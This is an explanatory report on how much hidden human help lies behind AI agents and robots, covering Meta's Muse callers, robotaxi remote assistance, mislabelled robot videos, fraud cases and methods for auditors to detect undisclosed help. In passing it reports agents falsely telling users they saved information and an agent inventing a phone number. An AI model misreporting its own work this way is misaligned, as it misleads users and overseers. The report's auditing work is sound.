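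The agent needed 0.4 interventions per call, and the clerk intervened in 25 per cent of the calls. She spent an average of 1.2 minutes per call, a tenth of the 12 minutes each call used to take. But the shop had one member of staff for each running agent, so it saved nothing unless she had other work to do between interventions. She was paid for 40 hours, the time 200 calls would have taken without the agent.

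The 1.2 minutes and the one clerk per agent are both accurate, so a seller could quote the first and a critic the second. The minutes show what the shop might save if it ran more agents. At four hours of help per agent per week, ten agents would fill the clerk's time. Because several agents can get stuck at once, requests would queue well before the shop reached ten.

Now suppose the clerk finds giving advice tedious and simply takes over the 30 calls on which she used to advise.

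| Rate | She advises where she can | She takes over instead |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per call | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Share of calls touched | 25% | 25% |
| Human minutes per call | 1.20 | 2.85 |
| Staff per running agent | 1 | 1 |

The number of interventions falls by more than a third while the clerk's work more than doubles. A company that reports only interventions per task therefore looks better when its staff do whole tasks themselves. Minutes of human work are harder to manipulate, although they leave out waiting time. Takeovers need to be listed separately because the agent did hardly any of the work in those tasks. All four rates also need to be reported with a success rate.

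### Meta's human callers

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Meta was testing human takeovers for its personal agent, Muse, which sends emails, shops and books travel for its user. Muse launched in the United States on 8 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*). Meta had been testing phone calls with employees since August and began offering them to the public in the days after the launch, according to KSL's copy of the Reuters story, *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. A user can ask Muse to call a business to book a haircut, for example, or to check whether a shop has something in stock, and Muse returns a transcript of the call. On 16 September, Muse's principal engineer announced a wider public trial of these calls.

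At about the same time, Meta started a separate internal test, switching on "human agent calls" for half of its employees and letting those who objected opt out. According to the announcement quoted in Koebler (2026), *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (from the news site 404 Media), Muse could now hand a request to "a trained human agent, who places the call and works it through". Meta described this as a confidential product that had not yet launched.

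The announcement said that people might make some calls, but apparently not all employees knew which ones. One employee wrote that a tester had learned only afterwards that the caller was human, and was worried about information shared in the belief that an AI would call. A vice president in Meta's Superintelligence Labs admitted that "it was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures, and told staff that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now.

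Other employees objected on several grounds. One warned that a single bug could leak unnecessary information to the callers. When Meta assured staff that the contractors had a lot of training in keeping data safe, an employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Another employee had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill and found from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call. The vice president apologised and promised that the contractor would not work for Meta again. Several people predicted bad press, and one pleaded with Meta to at least let users choose.

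Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the test was meant to help Meta build safety and privacy protections before a public release. He said Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures". As Stanciuc points out, he didn't specify what those disclosures would be or who would get them. The user and the person who answers the phone both have an interest in knowing who is calling.

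Neither Reuters nor 404 Media reports that a contractor placed a call for a member of the public. Koebler's claim that a core feature of Muse "will actually just be people working in a call center" therefore goes further than the evidence. The test covered only employees, so its size can't be inferred from Muse's 2.5 million downloads.

Nobody outside Meta knows how often contractors took over, even for the employees, so outsiders cannot calculate any of the four rates. The vice president wrote that some tests had shown success rates of 95 to 98 per cent with human callers, against a "lower percentage" for the AI. If the AI succeeded on 60 per cent of calls (an invented figure) and passed every failure to a contractor, who succeeded on 96 per cent of those, the combined service would succeed on 60 + 0.4 × 96, or about 98 per cent of calls. Meta could truthfully advertise that figure even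 though contractors had taken over 40 per cent of the calls.

Human callers may do better partly because they are human. An employee who had Muse call his insurance company complained that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". A better model might not solve that problem, so an operating domain for a calling agent should include a row for the businesses that accept calls from an AI, and a test should record refusals separately from calls the agent mishandled.

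In 2015, Facebook, now Meta, began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app that combined software with human workers. Media reports later estimated that people carried out around 70 per cent of M's tasks. The company closed M in 2018.

### Remote staff at Waymo and Cruise

Robotaxi companies publish a little more. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 people were on duty worldwide as remote assistance agents at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per person is lower, because some of the fleet will be charging or in a depot.

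At a rough estimate from Waymo's other figures, remote staff spend a little under two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for a request. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. The estimate leaves out mechanics, cleaners and other workers, who far outnumber the remote staff, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey.

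The last public figures for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, date from late 2023, shortly after California suspended its driverless permit. They come from a forum post by Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, and emails from a spokeswoman, so they are weaker evidence than a regulatory filing would be. Vogt was responding to a New York Times report that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

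| Measure | Cruise, 2023 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between sessions | 4 to 5 miles | Spokeswoman |
| Share of driving time in a session | 2 to 4% | Vogt |
| Remote assistants | 1 for every 15 to 20 driverless cars | Spokeswoman |
| All operations staff | 1.5 workers per car | New York Times |

Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* took the figures as evidence that AI still doesn't work by itself, while Vogt thought 2 to 4 per cent was too low to be worth reducing much further. The rows are compatible. Assuming the cars averaged 10 miles an hour in city traffic, they took 24 to 30 minutes to travel 4 to 5 miles, and 2 to 4 per cent of that is between half a minute and just over a minute. Sessions were thus frequent but short. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars would have been in a session for between 30 and 80 per cent of her shift.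 The last row is much higher because it includes everyone who kept the fleet running.

Vogt also objected to what the newspaper had counted. In remarks quoted in Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system*, he said the cars opened sessions before it was clear they needed help, and that many resolved the problem before a person looked.

Waymo makes the same objection and gives no rate. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey all seven refused to answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that the companies' numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and said the number of requests is immaterial because its cars resolve the vast majority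 before a remote worker answers.

This is a fair criticism of one number. But Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan, which excludes requests the car resolves by itself. Companies could address the complaint about comparability by publishing three counts per 1,000 miles: requests, replies from a person, and replies that changed what the car did. The trade-secret argument is harder for an outsider to judge, although Cruise disclosed two of its rates under pressure.

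Partial figures are easy to misread without a total. Motional reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent, and it credits better lane changes and avoidance. But the share would also fall if other kinds of request had increased, so the drop does not by itself show that people did less work.

In their letters, the companies distinguish between advising a car and driving it. Motional denies having "Remote Assistance Operators" because it calls them Remote Vehicle Assistance agents. Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff may drive a car remotely. As a last resort, they may take control at no more than 2 miles an hour and drive at up to 10. Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder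 at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles. Nobody has used the tool outside training. It is hard to say whether using it would count as very detailed advice or very limited driving, which is a reason to describe such cases in reports as well as categorize them.

A remote assistant's advice can also lead to a mistake when the car does all the driving. The companies all assured Markey that their cars ignore unsafe suggestions, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Markey has since asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

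### Who is steering the robot?

Videos of robots raise the same question, because a robot moves in much the same way whether software or a person with a headset controls it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos by six robot makers on 28 October 2026 for a statement, in the video or on the maker's own page, that the robot was acting by itself.

| Statement | Videos |
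|---|---|
| Autonomous | 3, all by Figure |
| Labelled in part | 1, by AGIBOT |
| None | 5: three by Boston Dynamics, one each by Unitree and UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1, by 1X |

Ten videos are too few to rank the makers, and one maker's practice can vary. In September, Unitree labelled a post "Fully Autonomous", but a month later it put no label on the launch film of its newest robot. A film without a label can't support a claim of autonomy, but it isn't evidence that somebody was steering the robot either.

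Accurate labels can still mislead, as they did with 1X's home robot NEO. When the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, an operator with a headset and controllers was steering it from another room. The reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X's launch video labeled two scenes as autonomous, in which NEO answers the door and puts away dishes. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied that every action the video presents as AI was entirely autonomous. Viewers had to notice that the other scenes had no label to work out that a person might have been steering NEO, whereas labeling the steered scenes would have made this clear to everyone.

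1X is clearer with owners about when a person is involved. According to its website, NEO works by itself by default, and owners can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely through a chore it doesn't know. Owners therefore know when a stranger may be seeing inside their home, whereas the tester at Meta didn't know whether a person was involved in the phone call.

Figure, whose three videos all carry a label, ends a test attempt and counts it as a failure if a person has to step in for safety. Under this rule, its robot succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts across 30 homes it had never been in, compared with 9 per cent without a new form of training. Figure ran the test itself, but the rule prevents this kind of human help from raising the score.

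Steering a robot also produces recordings it can learn from, and Motional uses its remote staff's decisions as training data. A new product may therefore have a good reason for a high intervention rate, and a buyer learns more from how the rate changes over a year than from the first month's rate.

### When regulators object

Several earlier services relied on people far more than their customers knew. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) lists three, and the table adds a fourth, M.

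| Service | What people did | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Presto Automation's drive-through voice system | Stepped in on orders from a distance | About 70% of orders, disclosed by Presto in 2023 |
| Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops | Reviewed purchases and labelled video | About 700 in 1,000 purchases in 2022, which Amazon disputes |
| Facebook's M | Carried out tasks | About 70% of tasks |
| Nate, a shopping app | Completed purchases by hand | Between 60 and 100% during parts of 2021 |

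Three of the four shares are about 70 per cent, but they measure different things. M's staff did the tasks themselves. Presto's off-site workers were involved in the orders, but the figure doesn't show whether they corrected one item or took the whole order. Amazon's staff reviewed purchases, so the figure doesn't show how often they had to change one.

American authorities acted against two of these companies. Presto had told investors that its voice system removed the need for people to take orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

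Federal prosecutors brought criminal fraud charges against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, in April 2025. According to the indictment, he told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases without human intervention, except in unusual cases, while hundreds of contractors were placing the orders. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero, which is lower than the press estimates in the table imply.

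Both cases protect investors, and neither involved the drive-through customers who thought a machine was taking their orders. Both came years after the claims, once the authorities had obtained internal records. They show that stating a false automation rate can be illegal, but they don't require companies to publish their rates.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead regulates the words used to market vehicles. It lets ministers reserve terms and symbols for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A business that uses a reserved term to market any other vehicle commits an offence. It is also an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely and legally drive itself.

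Use of the reserved terms depends on what a vehicle is authorised to do. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. An authorised vehicle must be able to do this safely and legally, and the authorisation can be limited to certain places and circumstances. A court hearing a case about a reserved term can therefore check whether the vehicle was on the list of authorised vehicles, without having to decide what "self-driving" means to the average customer.

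A similar rule for AI agents might reserve "autonomous" for agents that an outside body had tested in a stated operating domain. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose could serve as the list. The rule would cover a product whose calls people secretly make, if the testers found out, but it would be less effective when people only give the agent advice. A remote assistant who only answers a car's questions isn't watching it in order to intervene immediately, so the British definition seems to allow a great deal of such help. Anyone who adapted it would have to limit the minutes people spend helping the agent, or at least require companies to publish them. No government yet authorises software agents in this way, and without an authority behind it, a list of forbidden words would mostly lead marketing departments to use synonyms.

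### Is human backup a fault?

Engineers have good reason to keep people on call, since a car that asks about a strange obstacle is safer than one that guesses. The refund agent's operating domain depends on a clerk for the same reason. Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replies. In *Meta Muse is People*, a commentary on the Muse reports, the technology writer Siegler (2026) finds Meta's use of people unsurprising and expects more such hybrids as agents take on errands in the real world. He also points out that the feature was still in testing.

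If every intervention brought a penalty or bad press, companies would have a motive to remove human help before the agent could work without it. The invented phone number in the App Store experiment may have come from similar pressure.

These arguments justify using human backup, but they don't justify hiding it. A customer who wants a haircut may not care who books it, so a company that only offers to get the booking made is being honest even if a person rings the salon. If the company offers an AI that makes the booking by itself, that offer is false when a contractor makes the call. Siegler thinks the concealment damages trust, because Meta had promoted Muse by promising to keep each user's data in a sealed-off virtual machine. That promise covers where the software runs, but a contractor who calls about a medical appointment still has to be given the details needed to make the call.

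Hiding this human work also misleads business customers about price and availability. If people make four in ten of the calls, the price of the service depends on wages, so it may not fall as models improve or stay the same when a customer's volume doubles. The agent may also be available at midnight when the people behind it are not.

The employee who reported the tester's complaint could think of many situations in which he or she wouldn't want a human caller, even with a clear warning. A user in that position needs to be able to refuse a human caller before the call, and to have the AI try alone or not at all. Some users would then be accepting a lower success rate to avoid a human caller.

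For the courier agent in Cork, using the invented record from the first week, an honest notice to a prospective buyer could read:

> In one week the agent handled 200 calls to couriers. It made 180 itself, including 30 with advice from a clerk. The clerk dictated 5 more and made the other 15 herself. She spent 1.2 minutes per call on average, and one clerk was on duty for one agent from 9:00 to 17:00. Customers can ask us not to pass their details to a human caller.

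## Can an outside evaluator find undisclosed help?

According to the courier agent's notice, a clerk helped with 50 of 200 calls, but a prospective buyer has to trust the shop on this. An outside evaluator can look for signs of help that the shop didn't disclose, and her chances of finding them depend mostly on her access. She may see only what the agent produces, or she may also control the conditions it works in or be able to read the company's own records.

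### With outputs only

An evaluator who can only send requests and read replies can still look for signs of undisclosed human help by recording when each reply arrives. A person usually takes longer than software to do a task and stops work in the evening.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried a timing test on a large scale. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People could prompt their agents to post anything, and a security hole let outsiders post as any agent. Within days, the agents appeared to have founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity, which many commentators took as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

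Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the harness from the App Store experiment, which wakes an agent at set intervals. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while a person would prompt it at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (average gap)

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. About 15 per cent of these fell in the autonomous range, 55 per cent in the human-influenced range and 30 per cent in between. Li also traced six viral themes to their first posts, and none came from an account in the autonomous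 range.

Nobody knows how many of these labels are right, because Li had no accounts whose authorship was known. The main check was a shutdown after which every owner had to log their agent in again. Li reports that 88 per cent of the accounts posting in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, and concludes that human-driven accounts returned first, but elsewhere in the paper reports that the automatic agents did. Even if the 88 per cent is right, a quick return may only show that an owner was paying attention.

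The cut-offs are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, without human help. The CoV of its gaps is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts at one wake-up in four scores 0.87. It would score below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three wake-ups in four. An agent that posted every four hours for the two weeks of the study would score above 1 if the calculation counted the shutdown as one long gap.

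The agents' schedule is also uncertain. Li gives at least four hours between visits to the site, but Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe agents that download and follow the site's instructions every 30 minutes. An agent that did this, with a one-in-eight chance of posting each time, would average one post every four hours and score 0.94 without human intervention. Zerhoudi and colleagues also identified six changes to the site's instructions within 40 days, some of which changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Timing also varies between kinds of agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six that browse the web and found Claude fast and steady, Gemini slow and steady, and ChatGPT and AutoGen highly variable. A single cut-off for all of them would misclassify some.

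Regular timing doesn't rule out a person either. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's early data, typically 12 seconds apart when they commented on the same post. Li attributes this to scripts under human control. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) uses sub-second timestamps to argue that three other Moltbook agents were not human puppets. Posting at that speed can rule out a person typing each post, but a person could still have written the agent's instructions beforehand.

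Timing is more useful for comparing an agent with itself at different hours. An evaluator could send the courier agent similar requests at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If it took much longer or failed more often at night, she would have reason to ask whether staff were helping it. She would miss staff in another time zone who covered the night, and she could mistake delays from a busy server for human help. A company could also hide the difference in response time by holding back every reply for ten minutes.

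An evaluator can look for special treatment by sending the same request, unannounced, under several names, only some of which the company knows. If the known names get better results, someone may be giving them extra help. This test misses help that every customer gets. Results also vary somewhat between identical requests, as they did in the reruns in the harness studies, so the evaluator needs dozens of repeats to distinguish special treatment from ordinary variation.

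Tasks that the evaluator chooses and the company has never seen can expose rehearsed or carefully selected demonstrations. They are a poor test for live help, because a clerk can handle a new request as easily as an old one. Tasks outside the stated domain can also make an honest company look bad. Sending a hundred new tasks at once is a better test for hidden staff, since one clerk can't take over a hundred phone calls at the same time. If all the tasks finish promptly, takeovers can't explain many of the successes. If they queue, the delay may come from hidden staff or a shortage of computers.

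### With control of the setting

An evaluator who can change the agent's working conditions can remove a support and see how the results change. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, did this with their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to fetch trade records page by page from a faulty data service, drop duplicates and subtotals, and submit a clean set. On the published leaderboard, two leading models each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. The harness was doing the hard parts, which were retrying after errors, fetching successive pages, removing the duplicates and submitting the result.

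They gave those jobs back to the models and ran seven of the models both ways on the task with duplicates. The score is F1, which is 1 when the submitted records are exactly the right ones and 0 when none are right.

| Model | Harness does the work | Model does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 0.0 |
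| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.0 |

When the harness controlled the work, all seven models submitted identical files, but without it their scores ranged over the whole scale. Each score is the average of only five runs on one task, so the 0.4 is a rough estimate. In a separate set of 30 runs, GPT-4o solved the task 14 times.

The group also tried τ-bench, which tests agents on serving simulated customers. Switching between the four harnesses changed one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. The test used one run per task, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues point out that chance alone could produce differences of about that size.

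Removing a support shows that the result depended on it, but the reason can be trivial. In related runs, Llama fetched about 83 per cent of the records when the harness wrote out the records for it, but submitted nothing when it had to write out the whole set itself. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how it handles a faulty data service.

An evaluator who removes supports one at a time can also miss help. If a clerk and a checking program both catch wrong refund amounts, removing only one makes no difference, and the evaluator may conclude that the agent needs neither. She has to test the agent without both as well. The scoring can also hide the effect of removing a support. ComtradeBench's original scorer graded the form of a submission, and it gave an invented set of records the same score, 0.987, as the correct set.

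An evaluator can remove human help in the same way. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared search-and-rescue robots exploring by themselves with robots that had an operator, and recorded the operator's screens and speech. This comparison works when the evaluator knows about the operator. To remove a hidden operator, the evaluator has to find out where the help comes in or block every route it could take.

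An evaluator can also test inputs on both sides of the stated domain's boundary. The refund agent accepts messages in English of up to 500 words, so the evaluator could send one of 490 words, one of 510 and one in Polish. If the agent resolves the Polish request without trouble, a person may have stepped in, or the model may be able to read Polish, since a shop can state a domain narrower than the agent's abilities. The evaluator can use the results to decide where to look next, but this test doesn't detect help given inside the domain.

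### Cutting the link

The best-known attempt to limit human help by restricting communication was at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015. DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $2 million to the team whose robot did best on a course modelled on a disaster site. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, such as driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. DARPA wanted robots that could do more for themselves, so it degraded the connection between each robot and its operators.

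IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* explains the set-up. (IWL supplied the equipment that degraded the signal.)

| Connection | Outside the building | Inside the building |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and 3D scans from robot to operators | 300 million bits per second | The same speed, but only in one-second bursts between blackouts of up to about 30 seconds |
| Commands and status reports, both ways | 9,600 bits per second | 9,600 bits per second |

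The blackouts grew shorter during a run and stopped after 45 minutes. Teams didn't know when the next burst would come, so some sent three complete pictures a second, hoping one would get through.

*Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015) reports that only three of 23 teams finished all eight tasks. IWL observed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and inferred that they were more autonomous. IWL gives no figures for this, and a robot with an efficient operator would also use little data.

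People still did much of the work. The second-place team later wrote in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) that it had ended up using teleoperation. The robot Momaro came fourth, completing seven tasks in 34 minutes, before the blackouts were due to end. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) describes how Momaro's operators could wear a headset and move the robot's arms by moving their own hands. The operators used both the slow connection and the bursts of pictures to keep track of the robot's surroundings. *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge*, a commentator's account, reports that teams in a garage across the fairground made all the high-level decisions.

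None of this help was secret, but it shows that a test with a slow or broken link can miss an operator who gives occasional advice, because such a link stops only an operator who has to react at once. DARPA restricted the pictures far more than the commands. A connection of 9,600 bits per second carries about 1,200 characters per second, which is plenty for "move forward two inches". The robots could also stand still while the operator thought.

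Undisclosed help for a software agent can take even less data. A clerk's advice to the courier agent is one line of text, so an evaluator would have to block the channel completely. But most agents reach their model over the internet, and cutting that connection would also stop an agent that gets no undisclosed help. She could allow traffic only to the model's address, but she would then have to trust that the address leads to a model and not to human operators.

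### Measuring what help contributes

An evaluator who knows where people help may also want to know how much difference the help makes. Comparing the tasks that got help with those that didn't gives the wrong answer, because people tend to step in on the hard ones. Tasks that got help could fail more often even if every intervention made success more likely.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, solve this by assigning the help at random. Each time the agent reaches a decision of a chosen kind, such as proposing a refund, the software tosses a coin to decide whether a reviewer checks the proposal or it goes through unchecked. The run continues either way.

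For one decision, the effect of a review is

b(h) = E[Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) | Hₜ = h]

Here Hₜ is everything that has happened in the run before the toss at decision t, including the agent's proposal. Yₜ(1) is the final result if the reviewer checks this decision, and Yₜ(0) is the result if nobody does. Later decisions still depend on the coin in both cases. E stands for the average. No run can show both results for the same decision, but the coin makes the checked and unchecked groups alike except for the check. The average effect for all decisions of kind G is then

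τ(G) = E[sum of b(Hₜ) over the decisions in G] / E[number of decisions in G]

Suppose the refund agent makes 400 proposals, each in a separate request, and the coin selects 200 for review. Of the reviewed requests, 184 end correctly, compared with 170 of the others. Review therefore raises the success rate from 85 to 92 per cent, an estimated effect of 7 percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 13. Reviews probably help, though perhaps not enough to justify the clerk's time. When a run contains several such decisions, the calculation also has to account for the fact that they share one result.

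The Stanford group tried this on agents running on two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer was a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, so the results don't measure human help. On τ-bench's shop tasks, GPT-5 nano did better when the reviewer checked its order cancellations, but the effect of checking payment changes was too uncertain to show whether it helped. On tasks in a simulated phone, checking calculations involving time added 1.8 points on average, with an interval that included zero. Checking one tool from that group, a tool that builds timestamps, added 6.9 points. A company could use such figures to move its reviewers to where they help most, although with dozens of groups some apparent effects will be due to chance.

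The group also used the randomised runs to estimate the gain from always reviewing one kind of decision, compared with never reviewing anything. The group checked these estimates for nine kinds of decision, with GPT-5 nano in the shop, by running each policy 456 times. Both methods gave positive gains for all nine. This agreement is reassuring because the estimates from randomised runs need an extra assumption about how the effect varies between situations.

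The method can't detect undisclosed help, because it measures only the help the evaluator provides. Undisclosed help can also distort the result. If a hidden clerk corrects the unreviewed refunds, the two groups end up nearly the same and the official reviews look useless.

### With full access

A company's own records are the most direct evidence of what people did, but each of them leaves something out.

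| Record | What it can expose | What it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the agent's actions | Steps that a person took, and results with no matching action | Advice by phone or private chat; lines that somebody deleted | A clerk using the agent's login looks like the agent |
| Staffing records | Rotas, overtime and contractors that the company didn't mention | Engineers who help informally | A clerk on duty may have been idle or doing other work |
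| Prompts | Hints, worked examples and answers written for the test | Instructions that the company changed afterwards | A long prompt may be ordinary guidance |
| Code history | Fixes during the run and special rules for particular tasks | Settings kept outside the code | People can commit changes under the agent's name, or alter dates |

Logs are most useful when they can be compared with a record that somebody else keeps. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) compared what agents told users with the record of their tool calls, and found that some agents falsely reported saving or updating information when they hadn't called the tool to do it. The author works for the company behind the testing tool. The same kind of comparison can also reveal undisclosed help from people. If the bank's records show a refund but the agent's log has no payment, somebody else issued the refund.

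Careful reading also takes time. The App Store researchers had complete logs, and still found the invented phone number only after the run.

### Auditing the refund agent

Suppose a larger retailer wants to buy the refund agent from the kitchenware shop in Cork and hires an auditor first. She chooses a test for each claim in the shop's announcement and the agent's written operating domain.

| Claim | Test |
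|---|---|
| It settles 88 per cent of requests inside its domain correctly by itself | 300 new requests from inside the domain, judged by two clerks from another company |
| It never pays more than €80 without approval | Requests for €79, €81, €199 and €201, checked against the payment service's records |
| It hands requests from outside its domain to staff | 100 requests just outside: an order 61 days old, a message in French, a dish that cut somebody's hand |
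| People do only what the domain describes | Reruns with supports removed, then logs and staff hours |

She draws the 300 requests at random from the shop's latest customers, removes the names, and spreads the requests over three weeks without telling the shop which ones are tests. She chooses them herself so that the shop can't leave out the difficult ones. She reports the tests from outside the domain separately, because a combined success rate would not describe any real set of customers.

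Next she reruns 100 of the smaller requests in a test copy of the system. None of them needs approval, so the clerk should make no difference. The agent gets 88 right in one unchanged run, 86 in another, and 85 with all staff locked out. The drop to 85 is within the range she would expect from chance, but a drop to 65 would suggest that somebody had been helping. She then turns off the program that compares amounts with orders, the retry rule and the memory, first separately and then in pairs. These supports are part of the product, so a lower score without them would not indicate wrongdoing, but the retailer must make sure that the system it receives includes them.

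For 60 of the original 300 requests, she follows every step through the logs and the payment records. She finds no undisclosed intervention. If the true rate of such interventions is p and the requests are independent, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

For p = 5 per cent, (1 − p)⁶⁰ is about 4.6 per cent. Solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 4.9 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the rate could still be almost 5 per cent. The shop receives about 1,240 requests a month inside the domain, so that rate would mean about 60 requests a month.

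| Runs with no undisclosed intervention | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits hold only if she would notice every intervention. If she would catch only half of them, 60 clean runs would be consistent with an intervention rate of nearly 10 per cent. The runs must also be independent. She would learn much less from 60 versions of the same request about a broken casserole dish, all sent on one morning, than from 60 different requests sent on different days.

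Finally she compares the logs with the clerk's hours in an ordinary week before the shop knew about the audit. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.)

| Clerk's work | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving payments | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Settling requests that the agent handed over | 65 | 12 | 13 |
| Checking settled requests | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Other work on the rota | | | 17 |
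| Unexplained | | | 4 |
| Total | | | 40 |

Four hours could include 20 undisclosed takeovers of 12 minutes each, or just ordinary breaks. Comparing the payment service's records with the agent's log can help an evaluator tell which. The service recorded 214 refunds from the agent's account that week, but the agent's log has 211. The clerk remembers issuing the other three herself, logged in as the agent, because it had stalled.

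Three in 214 is 1.4 per cent. At that rate, 60 randomly chosen requests would contain no such payment about 43 per cent of the time, so the clean test is consistent with the three payments. The clerk was being helpful, and the shop may not have known. The shop still needs to correct its announcement, and the clerk needs her own login.

### Self-declaration or outside audit?

Few buyers could commission all this, so most rely on what developers publish. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025, shows that developers can publish little. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent.

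| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Gives users a detailed record of its actions and reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by a third party | 23 |
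| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only 4 of the 13 agents with the most autonomy have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A blank doesn't prove that a company did no testing, since it may have kept the results private, but outsiders can't tell the difference. Most of the index's findings concern safety, and none of the main ones is a rate of human help.

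Some technical disclosures reveal less than buyers may think. ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, so the site can verify which service the request came from. But the signature would presumably be the same if a person were steering the agent.

Companies have good reasons to keep many records private. Refund logs contain customers' addresses and complaints, and rotas contain employees' working hours. A competitor could copy a good prompt, and a thief could use it to look for ways around the refund limit. Published test tasks can end up in the next model's training data. Self-declaration is also cheap and quick, which matters when a product changes every week, and the developer knows more about its agent than any outside evaluator will.

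But the developer also has the most to gain from leaving something out. These reasons don't prevent an auditor from reading the records in confidence and publishing only totals.

| What the auditor needs | What she publishes | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model, harness and prompts | Whether they match the product on sale | The prompts |
| Permission to send unannounced tasks and switch off supports | Success rates with and without each support | The tasks |
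| Complete logs, and matching records from banks or phone companies | The number of mismatches | Customers' names and messages |
| Rotas, timesheets and contractors' invoices | Minutes of human help per task | Employees' names and pay |
| The code history for the test period | Whether anyone changed the agent during the test | The code |

She also needs the right to report that a company refused one of her requests. Otherwise the company could withhold the contractors' invoices and still advertise a clean audit.

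Often no single company can grant all this access. Staufer and colleagues point out that businesses build many agents on another company's platform. The platform's owner can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model. An auditor of such an agent would need permission from both companies, and perhaps from the model's developer.

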